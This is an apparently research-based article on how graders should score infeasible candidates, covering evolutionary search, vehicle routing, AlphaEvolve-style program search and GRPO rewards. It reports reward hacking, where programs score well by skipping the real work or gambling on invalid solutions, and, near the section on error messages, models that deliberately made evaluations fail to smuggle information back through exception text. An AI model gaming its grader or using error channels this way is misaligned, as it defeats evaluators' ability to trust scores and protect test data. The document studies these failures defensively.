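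Suppose 17 switches are on. Under feasibility-first ranking, the optimiser has to flip the last three together and leave the rest unchanged, which takes about 19,000 attempts on average. If the grader ignores the constraint and scores only the number of switches that are on, the optimiser can turn them on one by one, which takes fewer than 100 attempts on average.

With more switches and a wider gap, the difference quickly becomes very large. Yu and Zhou (2008), in *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, prove that using infeasible solutions can turn a hard problem into an easy one for an evolutionary algorithm. A problem is usually called easy here if the algorithm's average running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, and hard if the time grows faster than any such power.

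He, Zhou and Yao (2008), in *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, prove that partial credit can prevent a search from finding the best feasible candidate. They study the knapsack problem with an algorithm that keeps one candidate and never replaces it with a lower-scoring one. If a fixed penalty leaves any infeasible candidate with a higher score than the best feasible one, the algorithm may reach that infeasible candidate and then reject the best feasible one from then on. The expected time to find the best feasible candidate is therefore infinite in the worst case.

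A penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the excess weight can be too small to rank feasible loads above infeasible ones. Suppose there are 100 items with weights and values between 1 and 5, and the knapsack holds 10 units. Packing every item gives a value of about 300 and a penalty of only about 7, for a score of about 293, while no feasible load can score more than 50.

A better-chosen penalty can bring a search to the feasible region quickly. In one favourable case, every infeasible candidate scores below the best feasible one, and removing almost any item from an overweight load improves its score. In this case, He and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within one item of a feasible load in time proportional to n ln n, where n is the number of items.

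The penalty weight can therefore matter a lot even within a single type of problem. Zhou and He (2007), in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, found that the average time to solve the knapsack problem ranges from polynomial to exponential, depending on the weight. Higher weights help greatly in some of their examples and lower weights in others.

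Average running times can also be misleading. *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) re-examined two simple test problems from an earlier theoretical analysis and concluded that infeasible solutions mainly affect the probability of finding the optimum, not how the running time grows.

On the number line, a feasibility-first search that starts at a random number has a 50% chance of reaching 8 within three steps. Otherwise it stops at 3. Its average time to reach 8 is therefore infinite, but five independent runs have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once. When runs are this short, restarting may be simpler than giving partial credit.

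### Vehicle routing

Vehicle routing is a more realistic test. A fleet of vans has to visit every customer in the least total driving time, and each route has limits on its load and duration. *A Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Multi-Depot and Periodic Vehicle Routing Problems* (Vidal, Crainic and colleagues, 2011) presents a method called *hybrid genetic search*, which combines two existing solutions into a new one, improves it with small changes to the routes, and keeps it even if some routes break the limits.

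Each route has a penalised cost:

cost = driving time + w₁ × excess duration + w₂ × excess load

The cost of a solution is the sum of its routes' costs. The program keeps feasible and infeasible solutions in separate populations and ranks each solution within its own population, by cost and by how much it differs from its closest neighbours. An infeasible solution therefore can't push a feasible one out of the population. When the program chooses parents, it draws from both populations and compares these ranks, so a highly ranked infeasible solution can beat a feasible one with a middling rank.

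The initial weight for excess duration is 1. For excess load, it is the average distance between customers divided by the average customer's demand. Overloading a van by one average delivery therefore adds about as much to a solution's score as an average trip between two customers.

Every 100 iterations, the program checks what share of the last 100 new solutions met each limit after the route improvements but before any repair. It then adjusts the weights to keep the share of feasible solutions near 20%.

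| Share meeting the limit | Change to that limit's weight |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | Multiply by 1.2 |
| Between 15% and 25% | None |
| 25% or more | Multiply by 0.85 |

For example, if 8 of the last 100 solutions met the load limit and 40 met the duration limit, the weight on load rises by 20% and the weight on duration falls by 15%. Four increases in a row roughly double a weight. Nobody has to estimate a break-even weight to use the rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee that a weight will exceed its break-even value.

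The target of 20% is a compromise between three types of problem. When Vidal and colleagues tuned the settings automatically for each type, the best target was 10% for problems where customers need several visits over a planning period, 30% for problems where the fleet has several depots, and 20% for problems with both. They used the average for all three.

They also tested a version without infeasible parents. The table shows how far the average solution was above the best known cost.

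| Problem | Without infeasible parents | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated visits | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| Several depots | 0.45% | −0.01% |
| Both | 1.40% | 0.42% |

The negative figure means the average result was slightly better than the previous best. Running times were similar with and without infeasible parents. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the full method's results on a given instance typically varied by only 0.05 to 0.26 percentage points between runs, and the averages cover 10 to 42 instances.

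This experiment is good evidence for the full method, but the restricted version differed from it in two ways. It chose parents only from the feasible population, and it used a constant high penalty, which made it harder for the route improvements to pass through infeasible solutions. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, and it doesn't directly test Deb's rules.

Infeasible solutions also accounted for only part of the method's success. On the problems with repeated visits, removing the route improvements raised the gap to 4.24%, and removing the diversity controls raised it to 0.70%. Even without infeasible parents, the method's gap of 0.80% was smaller than those of two earlier methods with similar running times (1.45% and 1.82%).

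Later routing programs also adjust their penalty weights towards a target share of feasible solutions. *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (Vidal, 2020) presents a simpler open-source version for routing with load limits and keeps the 20% target. *PyVRP* (2024) also lets routes violate customers' delivery times while it improves them. Both versions of hybrid genetic search keep infeasible solutions during the run, but Vidal's program returns only the best feasible solution.

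Surry and Radcliffe (1997), in *The COMOGA Method*, use a target share of feasible candidates without penalty weights. Their algorithm selects candidates sometimes by objective and sometimes by violation, and adjusts how often it uses each. If too few are feasible, it selects by violation more often. On a set of problems that Michalewicz had studied, it was the only evolutionary method they knew of that found feasible solutions in every run.

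Researchers still disagreed about allowing infeasible solutions in vehicle routing when Vidal, Crainic and colleagues (2013) wrote *Time-Window Relaxations in Vehicle Routing Heuristics*. Allowing them can help a search move between very different feasible solutions, but it also enlarges the search space and makes each route change more complicated to evaluate.

### Repairing infeasible candidates

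An optimiser can try to repair an infeasible candidate and score the result, which avoids guessing how much credit the candidate deserves. Hybrid genetic search tries to repair half of the infeasible solutions. It temporarily multiplies the penalty weights by 10 and improves the routes again. If that fails, the 2011 version tries once more with the original weights multiplied by 100. A successfully repaired solution goes into the feasible population, and the original stays in the infeasible one.

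Repair made little difference there. Removing it changed the average gap from 0.20% to 0.19% on problems with repeated visits, from −0.01% to 0.07% with several depots, and from 0.42% to 0.54% with both. The adaptive weights were already producing feasible solutions, so repair was less necessary.

Whether infeasible candidates should earn partial credit matters more when feasible candidates are rare but easy to reach. In He, Zhou and Yao's small knapsack problem with 100 items, at least 99.8% of random loads are too heavy. One of their repair methods removes the items with the least value per unit of weight until the load fits, so the search has a feasible load from the start. They conclude that repair is more efficient than penalties for small and large knapsacks. Earlier experiments by Michalewicz had favoured a penalty for large knapsacks, but an additional experiment by He, Zhou and Yao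 supported repair.

A repair method must also specify whether the repaired candidate replaces the original. On the number line, if the optimiser repairs 4 to 3 and stores the 3, it will never get past 3 in steps of one. If it stores the 4 but gives it the repaired score of 3, an optimiser that accepts ties can continue to 5 and 6. The repaired score of 6 is 7, so the optimiser has crossed the gap. It may later move to 10, but repairing 10 gives 8, the correct answer.

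Surry and Radcliffe write that replacing an infeasible candidate with its repaired version usually speeds up local improvement but can make it harder to cross infeasible regions. They cite anecdotal evidence from Davis and Orvosh that replacing the candidate about 5% of the time works well. Repair may be impractical if checking a constraint takes a slow simulation, because the optimiser may have to test many changes before it finds one that satisfies it.

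Infeasible answers from a language model can also be starting points for repair. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two problems: colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour, and fitting a network onto the limited connections of a quantum computer using as few of its qubits (hardware units) as possible.

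Wang and colleagues' program accepts the model's answer if it is feasible. If not, a method called Feasibility Jump changes one variable at a time to reduce the weighted violation. When no single change helps, the method raises the weights of the violated constraints and continues. The researchers tested this on solvable problems, with five trials per problem and a 30-second limit.

| Starting point | Quantum: success | Quantum: average time | Quantum: gap to best known | Colouring: success | Colouring: average time |
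|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.2% | 5.05 s | 16.7% | 95.0% | 2.12 s |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 87.8% | 4.86 s | 15.1% | 95.3% | 2.08 s |
| Trained model, one answer | 87.3% | 4.97 s | 16.3% | 94.8% | 2.13 s |
| Trained model, eight answers | 91.4% | 4.06 s | 10.0% | 98.6% | 0.96 s |

A single answer from the trained model was hardly better than a random start, but generating eight answers gave clear gains. On the quantum problem, some of those gains didn't come from repair, since 23% of the eight-answer starting points were already feasible. In colouring, only 7% were, so repair probably accounts for more of the improvement there.

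In colouring, the method cut the average time by 1.16 seconds, but generating the eight answers took another 16.6 seconds on average, so the complete process was slower than starting at random. Most of the saving may also have come from fewer failures. The failure rate fell from 5.0% to 1.4%, which alone would cut the average time by about 1.1 seconds if each failure used the full 30 seconds. The better argument for this method is that it solved more problems and, on the quantum problem, found solutions that used fewer qubits.

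### Five checks before giving partial credit

A few short experiments can help decide whether partial credit is worth trying. The sample sizes below are only suggestions.

| Property | Experiment | Result that favours partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feasible candidates | Generate 1,000 candidates and count the feasible ones | Few or none are feasible |
| Connectedness | Run feasibility-first searches from different feasible starts, then try to move between the results in small steps | The steps between good results pass through infeasible candidates |
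| Position of the best solution | Loosen each limit slightly and search again | The best objective improves |
| Ease of repair | Spend a fixed amount of time repairing each of 50 infeasible candidates | Many become feasible with good objectives |
| Usefulness of the violation | Compare the violations of those 50 candidates with the repair effort and the repaired objectives | Smaller violations usually lead to easier repairs and better results |

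When few candidates are feasible, the search needs some way to find the feasible region. That is a reason to give infeasible candidates credit for smaller violations, but not for better objective values, which could pull the search further away. In the small knapsack problem, almost every random load is infeasible, and the logarithmic penalty leads the search towards packing everything.

A better reason to give infeasible candidates credit for their objective value is that the feasible region is split or the best solution lies at a constraint limit. An optimiser can get stuck even in a connected region. For example, a haulier can get from any feasible load to any other by emptying the van and refilling it, but an optimiser that accepts only improvements won't remove the first box. Adding a better box first may temporarily overload the van, and as in Kužel and colleagues' network problem,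 the penalty must be modest for the search to pass through that infeasible state.

If repair is quick and reliable, the repaired objective is often a better guide than the violation. On the number line, 4, 6 and 9 all have a violation of 1, but their nearest feasible numbers are 3, 7 and 8. The violation measures the distance to a feasible number but doesn't measure how good that number is. If violation predicts neither the repair effort nor the repaired objective, the grader needs a better measure of violation, and increasing the penalty weight won't help.

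Partial credit helps least when most candidates are feasible, the feasible region is connected, and the best solutions are well inside the constraints. Venkatraman and Yen note that even discarding every infeasible candidate may work well when the feasible region is convex and covers much of the search space.

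## Scoring programs in a search run by a language model

A language model can read the score of the program it is about to edit, along with any error message. The grader's output therefore affects both which programs survive and what the model writes next.

### Where the score enters the loop

Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, describe the search as five steps that repeat until the budget runs out:

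1. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores.
3. The language model edits the parent to produce a new program.
4. The grader runs the new program and scores the result.
5. The system adds the program to the database and updates the settings that guide later choices.

An infeasible program's score can keep the program out of the database at step 5, lower its chance of becoming a parent at step 1, and be shown to the model at step 2.

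The effect of a bad score depends on how the search chooses parents. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes circle-packing experiments in which a program scores its packing's sum of radii divided by 2.635 if the packing is valid, and 0 if it is invalid. A program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a temperature. At T = 1, a program that scores 0.95 is only 2.6 times as likely to be chosen as an invalid one. At T = 4, which one of the paper's pools uses to encourage exploration, it is 1.3 times as likely.

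The simplest version of the search kept up to 1,000 programs in a single pool and had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, so it rarely had to remove any. About 9% of its proposals were invalid. If the valid ones scored around 0.9, invalid programs would have made up roughly 4% of the parents by the end. An auditor who saw only the grader might assume that a score of 0 had removed invalid programs from the pool.

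### Google's advice on partial credit

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Many people who write graders will start from the AlphaEvolve guide, which gives several kinds of advice about infeasible programs.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for code that fails basic checks, and recommends the same scores as a defence against reward hacking. It also recommends soft penalties and a score of 0.8 for passing four tests out of five. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when the score is the objective minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may raise the score by ignoring the constraints. It recommends increasing the weight "substantially" to prevent this.

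Each of these can be good advice, but combining them takes some arithmetic. Suppose AlphaEvolve is speeding up a sorting program that must pass five tests. The objective is the share of the original running time saved, from 0 to 1, and the penalty is the share of tests failed. Program M saves all the time by returning immediately without sorting anything.

| Program | Time saved | Tests passed | Share passed if any test fails, otherwise time saved | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 6 | −10,000 for any failure | Score bands |
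|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.65 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 82.5 |
| H | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 55 |
| J | 0.95 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −10,000 | 40 |
| K | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −10,000 | 40 |
| M | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −10,000 | 0 |

If failing programs score their share of tests passed, J and K both outrank G, the best program that works. Giving a near miss 0.8 is safe only if every correct program scores more than 0.8. That is impossible when the objective is negated running time, because every correct program's score is then negative. Google tells users to negate anything they want to minimise. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* includes an example program that runs in 12.45 milliseconds and scores −12.45, so even M, which scores 0, would outrank it.

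With a penalty weight of 1, J still beats G. The break-even weight for J and H is (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.2 = 4.25. Since the objective can't vary by more than 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.2, any weight above 5 ranks every correct program above every incorrect one. For this kind of score, "substantially" means more than the number of tests. Adding tests without raising the weight makes the grader more lenient. With 100 tests and a weight of 6, failing one test lowers the score by only 0.06, so a program as fast as J that failed one test would score 0.89 and win again.

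A penalty weight of 6 also lets programs that fail tests keep some credit for speed. J and K fail the same number of tests, but J scores higher because it is faster.

Giving every incorrect program a flat score of −10,000 ranks the correct programs first and removes the credit for the objective, but it leaves J, K and M tied. Adding the share of tests passed would separate them again, with scores of −9,999.2 and −10,000. But Google says AlphaEvolve ignores programs with such scores, and Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that a model may not notice small numerical differences in its prompt. It suggests a readable range such as 0 to 100.

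The last column uses score bands on that scale. A program that passes every test scores 50 + 50 × time saved, and any other program scores 50 × the share of tests passed. *Scoring approaches* contains nearly the same idea in a formula for a game-playing program:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w < 1

No number of points can make up for a lost match. In the sorting example, passing every test corresponds to winning a match, and a score of −10,000 can still be used for code that can't run at all.

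However, the scale has to suit the rule for choosing parents. Under the exponential rule with T = 1, G would be e^42.5 times as likely to become a parent as J, so J would practically never be chosen. The system would need to use a temperature 100 times higher, or select on scores from 0 to 1 and show the model scores from 0 to 100.

Google's other remedy for ignored penalties is to state in the problem description that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score. The rule may change what the model writes, but it doesn't change which programs the search keeps. At a penalty weight of 1, J still has the best score in the batch.

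Returning several metrics can also undo the bands. If the grader reports time saved and tests passed separately, AlphaEvolve keeps the best program on each metric, according to Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*. M has the best time, so it stays in the database and can become a parent however low its combined score is. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* avoids most of this problem by measuring performance only after a program passes its correctness tests. It recommends performance scores of zero for code that fails the basic checks. That works for time saved, but zero is the best possible score if the metric is negative running time.

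### Validity multipliers and discarded programs

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues multiply the objective by 1 if a candidate is valid and by 0 if it isn't, which has the same weakness. The multiplier works for circle packing because a sum of radii is never negative. In *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Google also has users evolve a program for the travelling salesman problem, where the metric is the negative length of the tour. With a validity multiplier, a program that left out half the cities would score 0 and beat every complete tour.

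A multiplier that sets the score of every infeasible program to zero gives no credit for a smaller violation, so a program whose packing has one tiny overlap ties with one that crashes. This probably made little difference in most of Wang, Shojaee and colleagues' runs, where 0.4% to 8.8% of proposals were invalid across five versions of the search. It could matter a lot in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), where the model's first program was feasible for only 2 of 10 task families.

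Some systems discard invalid programs altogether. *X-evolve* (2025) excludes programs that are invalid or time out from its database, and FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, also discarded invalid programs. FunSearch lost little by doing so because, according to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, it used millions of samples from small models and its prompts contained only previous solutions. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, but each can take hours to evaluate, and its prompts can include feedback. Discarding a nearly valid program therefore wastes more computation in AlphaEvolve, and the model has a better chance of learning something from such a program.

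Hard gates can still produce good results. Georgiev and colleagues used one in a search for ways to fit n squares into a unit square with the largest total side length. Any arrangement with an overlap or overhang scored minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for seven values of n between 10 and 50, but not for some larger values. They didn't report a run with partial credit, so it's unclear whether the gate caused those misses.

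### A smoother score is not always credit for infeasibility

Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores guided some searches better than discrete ones. Their example is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, or minus infinity if any two cylinders overlap. They instead minimised

sum over all pairs of (2 − d)²

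where d is the distance between the axes of two cylinders. Two cylinders touch when d is exactly 2, so the sum is zero only if all 21 pairs touch.

For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which is close enough to zero to start on a rigorous proof. For eight, it couldn't get below 0.003. This was expected because eight cylinders have 26 adjustable numbers and 28 pairs that must touch, while seven have 22 numbers and 21 pairs. The grader also required all the contacts to lie inside a box 100 units wide, because rounding errors could otherwise give nearly parallel cylinders a falsely low sum.

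The continuous score changed two things at once, as the scores for a single pair show.

| Distance between axes | Touching pairs (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Squared error, overlaps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | −∞ | 0.01 | Rejected |

Moving the cylinders from 2.5 to 2.1 apart improves the squared error but not the count. Both positions are legal, so the squared error is only a smoother objective here. At 1.9 the cylinders overlap, and the arrangement gets credit under the squared error that it would not get under the count. The score in the last column keeps the smoother objective but gives no credit for overlaps.

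Georgiev and colleagues describe the continuous version as faster and more successful, but they report no figures for the count and no test of anything like the last column. Their result supports smoother scores in general but doesn't show that infeasible arrangements need credit.

A score can also give credit for reducing violations without being smooth. In another problem, AlphaEvolve searched for 2^(k−2) + 1 points that contain no convex polygon with k corners, minimising the number of such polygons. With k = 8, this count can take a great many values, because 65 points contain about 5 billion groups of eight. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve reached a single polygon but never zero. Earlier proofs had already shown that zero is impossible for k up to 6.

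Smoothing the objective first is usually safer for someone writing a grader. The grader can score the sorting program on its exact running time instead of on whether it beats a target, and this gives no credit to programs that fail a test.

### Can error messages replace partial credit?

J and K both score 40 in the bands, but they may have failed different tests. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) notes that programs with similar accuracy can fail for very different reasons, and its system includes examples of the failures in later prompts. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026) recommends telling the model the specific violation, for example that a tour visits city 4 twice and leaves out city 3, because this helps it repair the tour far more than the word "invalid" does.

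In Google's circle-packing tutorial, solutions with overlapping circles all score minus infinity, so only a message can convey what went wrong. Google says that this explanation goes back to Gemini, the model that writes the programs. But *Evaluator implementation patterns* says that AlphaEvolve doesn't use failure logs as a search signal and that they are useful for analysis afterwards. Both can be true if the explanation reaches Gemini but doesn't affect which programs become parents.

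In some systems, a program's error message reaches the model only if the program scores well enough to be selected. Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, built a grader for OpenEvolve that can list the constraints a program has violated. The list is stored with the program and enters the prompt only when the search selects that program again. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes the same behaviour in its OpenEvolve runs. If a hard gate stops the search from ever selecting failed programs, their error messages never reach the model, so failed programs in such a system need some partial credit in the score for the messages to be useful.

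Semmelrock and colleagues use easy problems to give programs partial credit. A wrong answer to one training problem earns nothing for correctness, but a program can still score by solving others. They start from an empty program and strongly recommend including some easy problems so that early programs can score above zero. On two of their three industrial problems, the evolved programs solved every test instance. On the third, where the messages listed violated constraints, four runs solved between 82% and 89%. They left measuring each component's contribution to future work.

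A search can also use the message before the program reaches the database. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, an infeasible program goes back to the model with feedback for up to three repair attempts. The feedback then doesn't depend on the program's score, but each attempt requires another model call and another evaluation.

Two controlled comparisons suggest that giving the model written feedback along with a score improves results. *JET* (2026) kept the scoring procedure fixed and compared runs with and without written diagnostics. The average reward was 0.698 with diagnostics versus 0.658 without, and 0.687 versus 0.661 on separate tasks. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), the result on a plotting benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30 when the model received only the score. In both cases, the feedback came from a language model acting as judge, which could suggest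 improvements, while most error messages do not.

Giving the model more feedback doesn't always help. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) compared showing the model its best and latest programs, with their scores, to asking it for independent attempts. Feedback gave a clear gain in only one of four conditions, but that gain was large, from 0.146 to 0.349. Lin and colleagues told the model which parts of a program had changed and how this had affected each metric. For programs that rank search results, this raised average quality from 0.323 to 0.346, but on circle packing their method did about as well as existing ones.

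None of these experiments replaced numerical credit for infeasible programs with messages. A direct test would run the same search with and without that credit and with and without messages, repeating each of the four combinations several times. Until someone does that, it seems sensible to provide both, since writing a specific message takes little extra work once the grader has measured the violations.

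Raw error messages carry a risk because the program can control what they contain. In two of the *AgenticEvolve* runs, models deliberately made evaluations fail to get information back. One program simulated about 150 packing rules and returned their rankings in the text of an exception. Neither program leaked the hidden test data, but the error messages could have carried it. A grader should write its own messages from the violations it measured and report only the type of any crash.

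### A grader with violation credit and no objective credit

The pseudocode below combines the score bands with messages that the grader itself writes. L and U are proven lower and upper limits on the objective of any feasible candidate. Higher objectives are better.

```
function grade(program):
    output, failure = run(program, time_limit)
    if failure:
        return 0, "failed: " + type(failure)
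    if output has the wrong shape or any non-finite number:
        return 0, "unusable output"
```

    for each constraint c:
        excess[c] = max(0, amount_over(c, output) / scale[c])
    if any excess is non-finite:
        return 0, "could not measure violations"

    if max(excess) > tolerance:
        v = sum(excess)
        return 1 + 48 / (1 + v), describe_largest(excess)

    f = objective(output)
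    if f is non-finite or f < L or f > U:
        stop the run and alert a person
    return 50 + 50 * (f - L) / (U - L), "feasible"
```

Failed programs score 0, infeasible ones between 1 and 49, and feasible ones between 50 and 100. The grader calculates the objective only after a program satisfies the constraints, so an infeasible program can't raise its score with a good objective value.

When the task is to pack 26 circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii, L is 0. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877, which can serve as U. The best known packings have a sum of about 2.636 and score 95.8. If violations are measured relative to the typical radius of 0.1, a packing whose only fault is an overlap of 0.01 has a violation of 0.1 and scores 44.6, whatever its sum of radii.

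Twenty-six circles of radius zero score 50, which beats that near miss. Georgiev and colleagues mention that the search sometimes drifts toward trivial solutions. If trivial solutions fill the database, the system can, without changing the grader, reserve some parent choices for the best infeasible programs, much as hybrid genetic search keeps a separate population for infeasible solutions.

Google recommends testing an evaluator on deliberately broken functions before a run. For this grader, five small programs would cover most mistakes.

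| Test program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Runs forever | 0 |
| Returns NaN for one radius | 0 |
| Small circles, with one overlap of 0.01 | 44.6 |
| Large circles, with one overlap of 0.01 | 44.6 |
| Every radius is zero | 50 |

If the packing with large circles scores higher than the one with small circles, the objective is leaking into the infeasible band.

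## Scoring programs when the score trains the model

When a score trains a model, rewarding infeasible programs leads the model to write more of them, and an acceptance test at the end can only reject them. Many systems that train this way also rescale the scores before updating the model, so a formula can behave differently as a reward than in a search.

### Scores relative to a group

The method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It works as follows:

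1. The model writes several programs, called samples, for the same problem.
2. The grader gives each sample a reward.
3. The trainer turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how far the sample is above or below the rest of its group.
4. The trainer adjusts the model so that samples with positive advantages become more likely and samples with negative ones less likely.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, give the formula for step 3:

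advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four infeasible programs, with 1, 1, 2 and 3 violations. The programs that break more constraints have better objective values, which I scale from 0 to 1. Each cell in the last three columns gives the reward, then the advantage in brackets.

| Violations | Objective | Hard gate | Violation credit only | Soft gate |
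|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 (0) | −0.03 (+0.90) | 0.25 (−1.36) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 (0) | −0.03 (+0.90) | 0.35 (−0.52) |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 (0) | −0.06 (−0.30) | 0.50 (+0.73) |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 (0) | −0.09 (−1.51) | 0.55 (+1.15) |

Under the hard gate, all the rewards are equal, so there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the group. The same would happen if all four programs were feasible and equally good.

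The violation credit deducts 0.03 per violation, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so the advantages range from −1.51 to +0.90. Deducting 3 points per violation would give exactly the same advantages.

The soft gate is the objective minus 0.15 per violation, and here it reverses the order. Training reinforces the program with three violations most strongly and makes the two closest to feasible less likely. Only a larger deduction relative to the objective would help, since multiplying the whole reward by ten scales both equally.

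### A hard gate against a soft gate

Massoudi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two gates. In their knapsack variant, a program chooses a set of items, and the objective adds up the items' values and a bonus or loss for certain pairs. A feasible set must keep the number of items between two limits, include any items that others in the set require, avoid forbidden pairs, and take at most one item from each group.

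The instances are meant to be hard for simple methods. In one common type, items are worth between −2 and 2 on their own, but a pair can add or subtract up to 20. A program that picks the items with the highest individual values first will therefore often do badly.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model for writing code. In each of 90 training steps, it received four problems and wrote 64 programs for each, making 23,040 programs in all. Each program had five seconds to run. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each resulting model on 1,000 new instances.

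The reward had three parts:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.2 × execution + 0.7 × objective

The format part checks the layout of the model's answer, and the execution part checks that the code runs and returns the right kind of output. The objective part is the program's objective value divided by an estimate of the best possible value. With the hard gate, any violation sets this part to zero. The soft gate replaces it with

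objective − 0.15 × number of violations

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Everything else stayed the same.

| Result, averaged over three seeds | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| Instances with a feasible solution | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Mean gap to the best known solution | 4.09% | 43.50% |

The second row adds little to the first, because the comparison counts every infeasible solution as a gap of 100%. Infeasible solutions make up 42.6% of the soft gate's total, so they account for 42.6 points of its 43.5% average gap. Its feasible solutions have an average gap of about 1.6%, against about 2.0% for the hard gate's. This suggests that the soft gate's problem was almost entirely feasibility. It doesn't show that the soft gate's feasible solutions were better, because they may have come from easier instances.

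The hard-gate result is also close to the best on this benchmark. Google's CP-SAT solver and two simpler methods each found feasible solutions for 98.3% of instances. All the hard-gate model's failures were timeouts, and none of its finished programs broke a constraint.

Nearly all the feasible programs the model had learned to write used simulated annealing and included a check that kept infeasible solutions out of the search. In one common version, the program tries random changes until one produces a feasible solution, and only then compares objectives.

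### The hard gate still gives violation credit

The hard gate covers only the objective part of the reward. The execution part, which both versions share, adds 0.3 for a feasible solution and deducts 0.03 for each violation, up to a maximum of 0.2. Infeasible programs can therefore still receive different scores, so this result doesn't support scoring them all the same.

The table below gives the total reward for several programs early in training. The totals assume that each program has the right format and earns the other execution points, except for the one that crashes.

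| Program | Objective | Total with hard gate | Total with soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0.5 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Feasible | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 violation | 0.9 | 0.174 | 0.699 |
| 3 violations | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.477 |
| 7 or more violations | 0.9 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Crashes | none | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The hard gate ranks programs almost as Deb's rules do, with crashes last. It scores infeasible programs by how many constraints they break, ignoring their objective values, and violations beyond the seventh make no difference. With the soft gate, a program that breaks one constraint scores higher than a feasible program with an objective of 0.5.

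Each violation lowers the total reward by only 0.006, but under GRPO its effect on the advantages depends on the other programs in the group. For the earlier group of four infeasible programs, the full hard-gate recipe gives the advantages in the "violation credit only" column, provided the programs differ only in their violations. If a fifth program is added that is feasible with an objective of 0.5, its advantage is +2.00 and the other four lie between −0.47 and −0.54, so the violation credit barely separates them. The credit therefore guides the model mainly when the group has no feasible program, and no schedule is needed to phase it out.

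Other small terms grow in the same way. Early in training, the execution part gives points if the code contains a word such as "graph" or "neighbor", which is meant to encourage programs that take the pairs into account. This bonus is worth 0.04 of the total reward, while the whole range of violation credit, from one violation to seven, is worth only 0.034. In a group with no feasible program, using one of these words could therefore count for more than fixing six violations. The bonus drops to a fifth of its size after 40% of the training, which limits the harm.

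It isn't clear how much the violation credit contributed. One variant gave every program that ran but broke constraints a flat 0.5 in the execution part of the score, however large the violations were. Its pass rate fell to 74.8%, but the variant also removed the bonus for code structure and a penalty for simple sorting methods, so any of these changes could explain the fall.

### How much the gate explains

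The soft gate in this experiment had a low penalty weight. One violation lowers the reward by 0.171 across all its parts, so a violation increases the net reward whenever it raises the objective by more than 0.24. Leaving out a costly prerequisite can raise the objective by that much, and broken prerequisites were the soft-gate model's most common failure.

For objectives between 0 and 1, the deduction would have to exceed about 0.91 per violation to rank every feasible program above every infeasible one. Massoudi and colleagues tried only 0.15. With a deduction of 1, the soft gate would be nearly the same as the hard gate, so the pass rate presumably recovers somewhere between 0.15 and 1. The experiment is good evidence against a small deduction, but it can't rule out a soft gate with a properly chosen weight.

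Results from another variant suggest that objective credit can do harm even with the hard gate in place. This variant gave programs that beat a simple greedy solver a bonus of 1 point plus 10 times the margin, and deducted 0.5 from those that did worse. The formula has no feasibility condition. If this bonus has the same weight of 0.2 as the rest of the execution part, an infeasible program that beats the greedy solver by 0.1 gains 0.4, which is more than six times the bonus for being feasible. The pass rate fell to 65.3%, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned "to gamble on high-scoring but invalid solutions".

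That explanation fits the formula, but nearly every change to the recipe had a similar effect.

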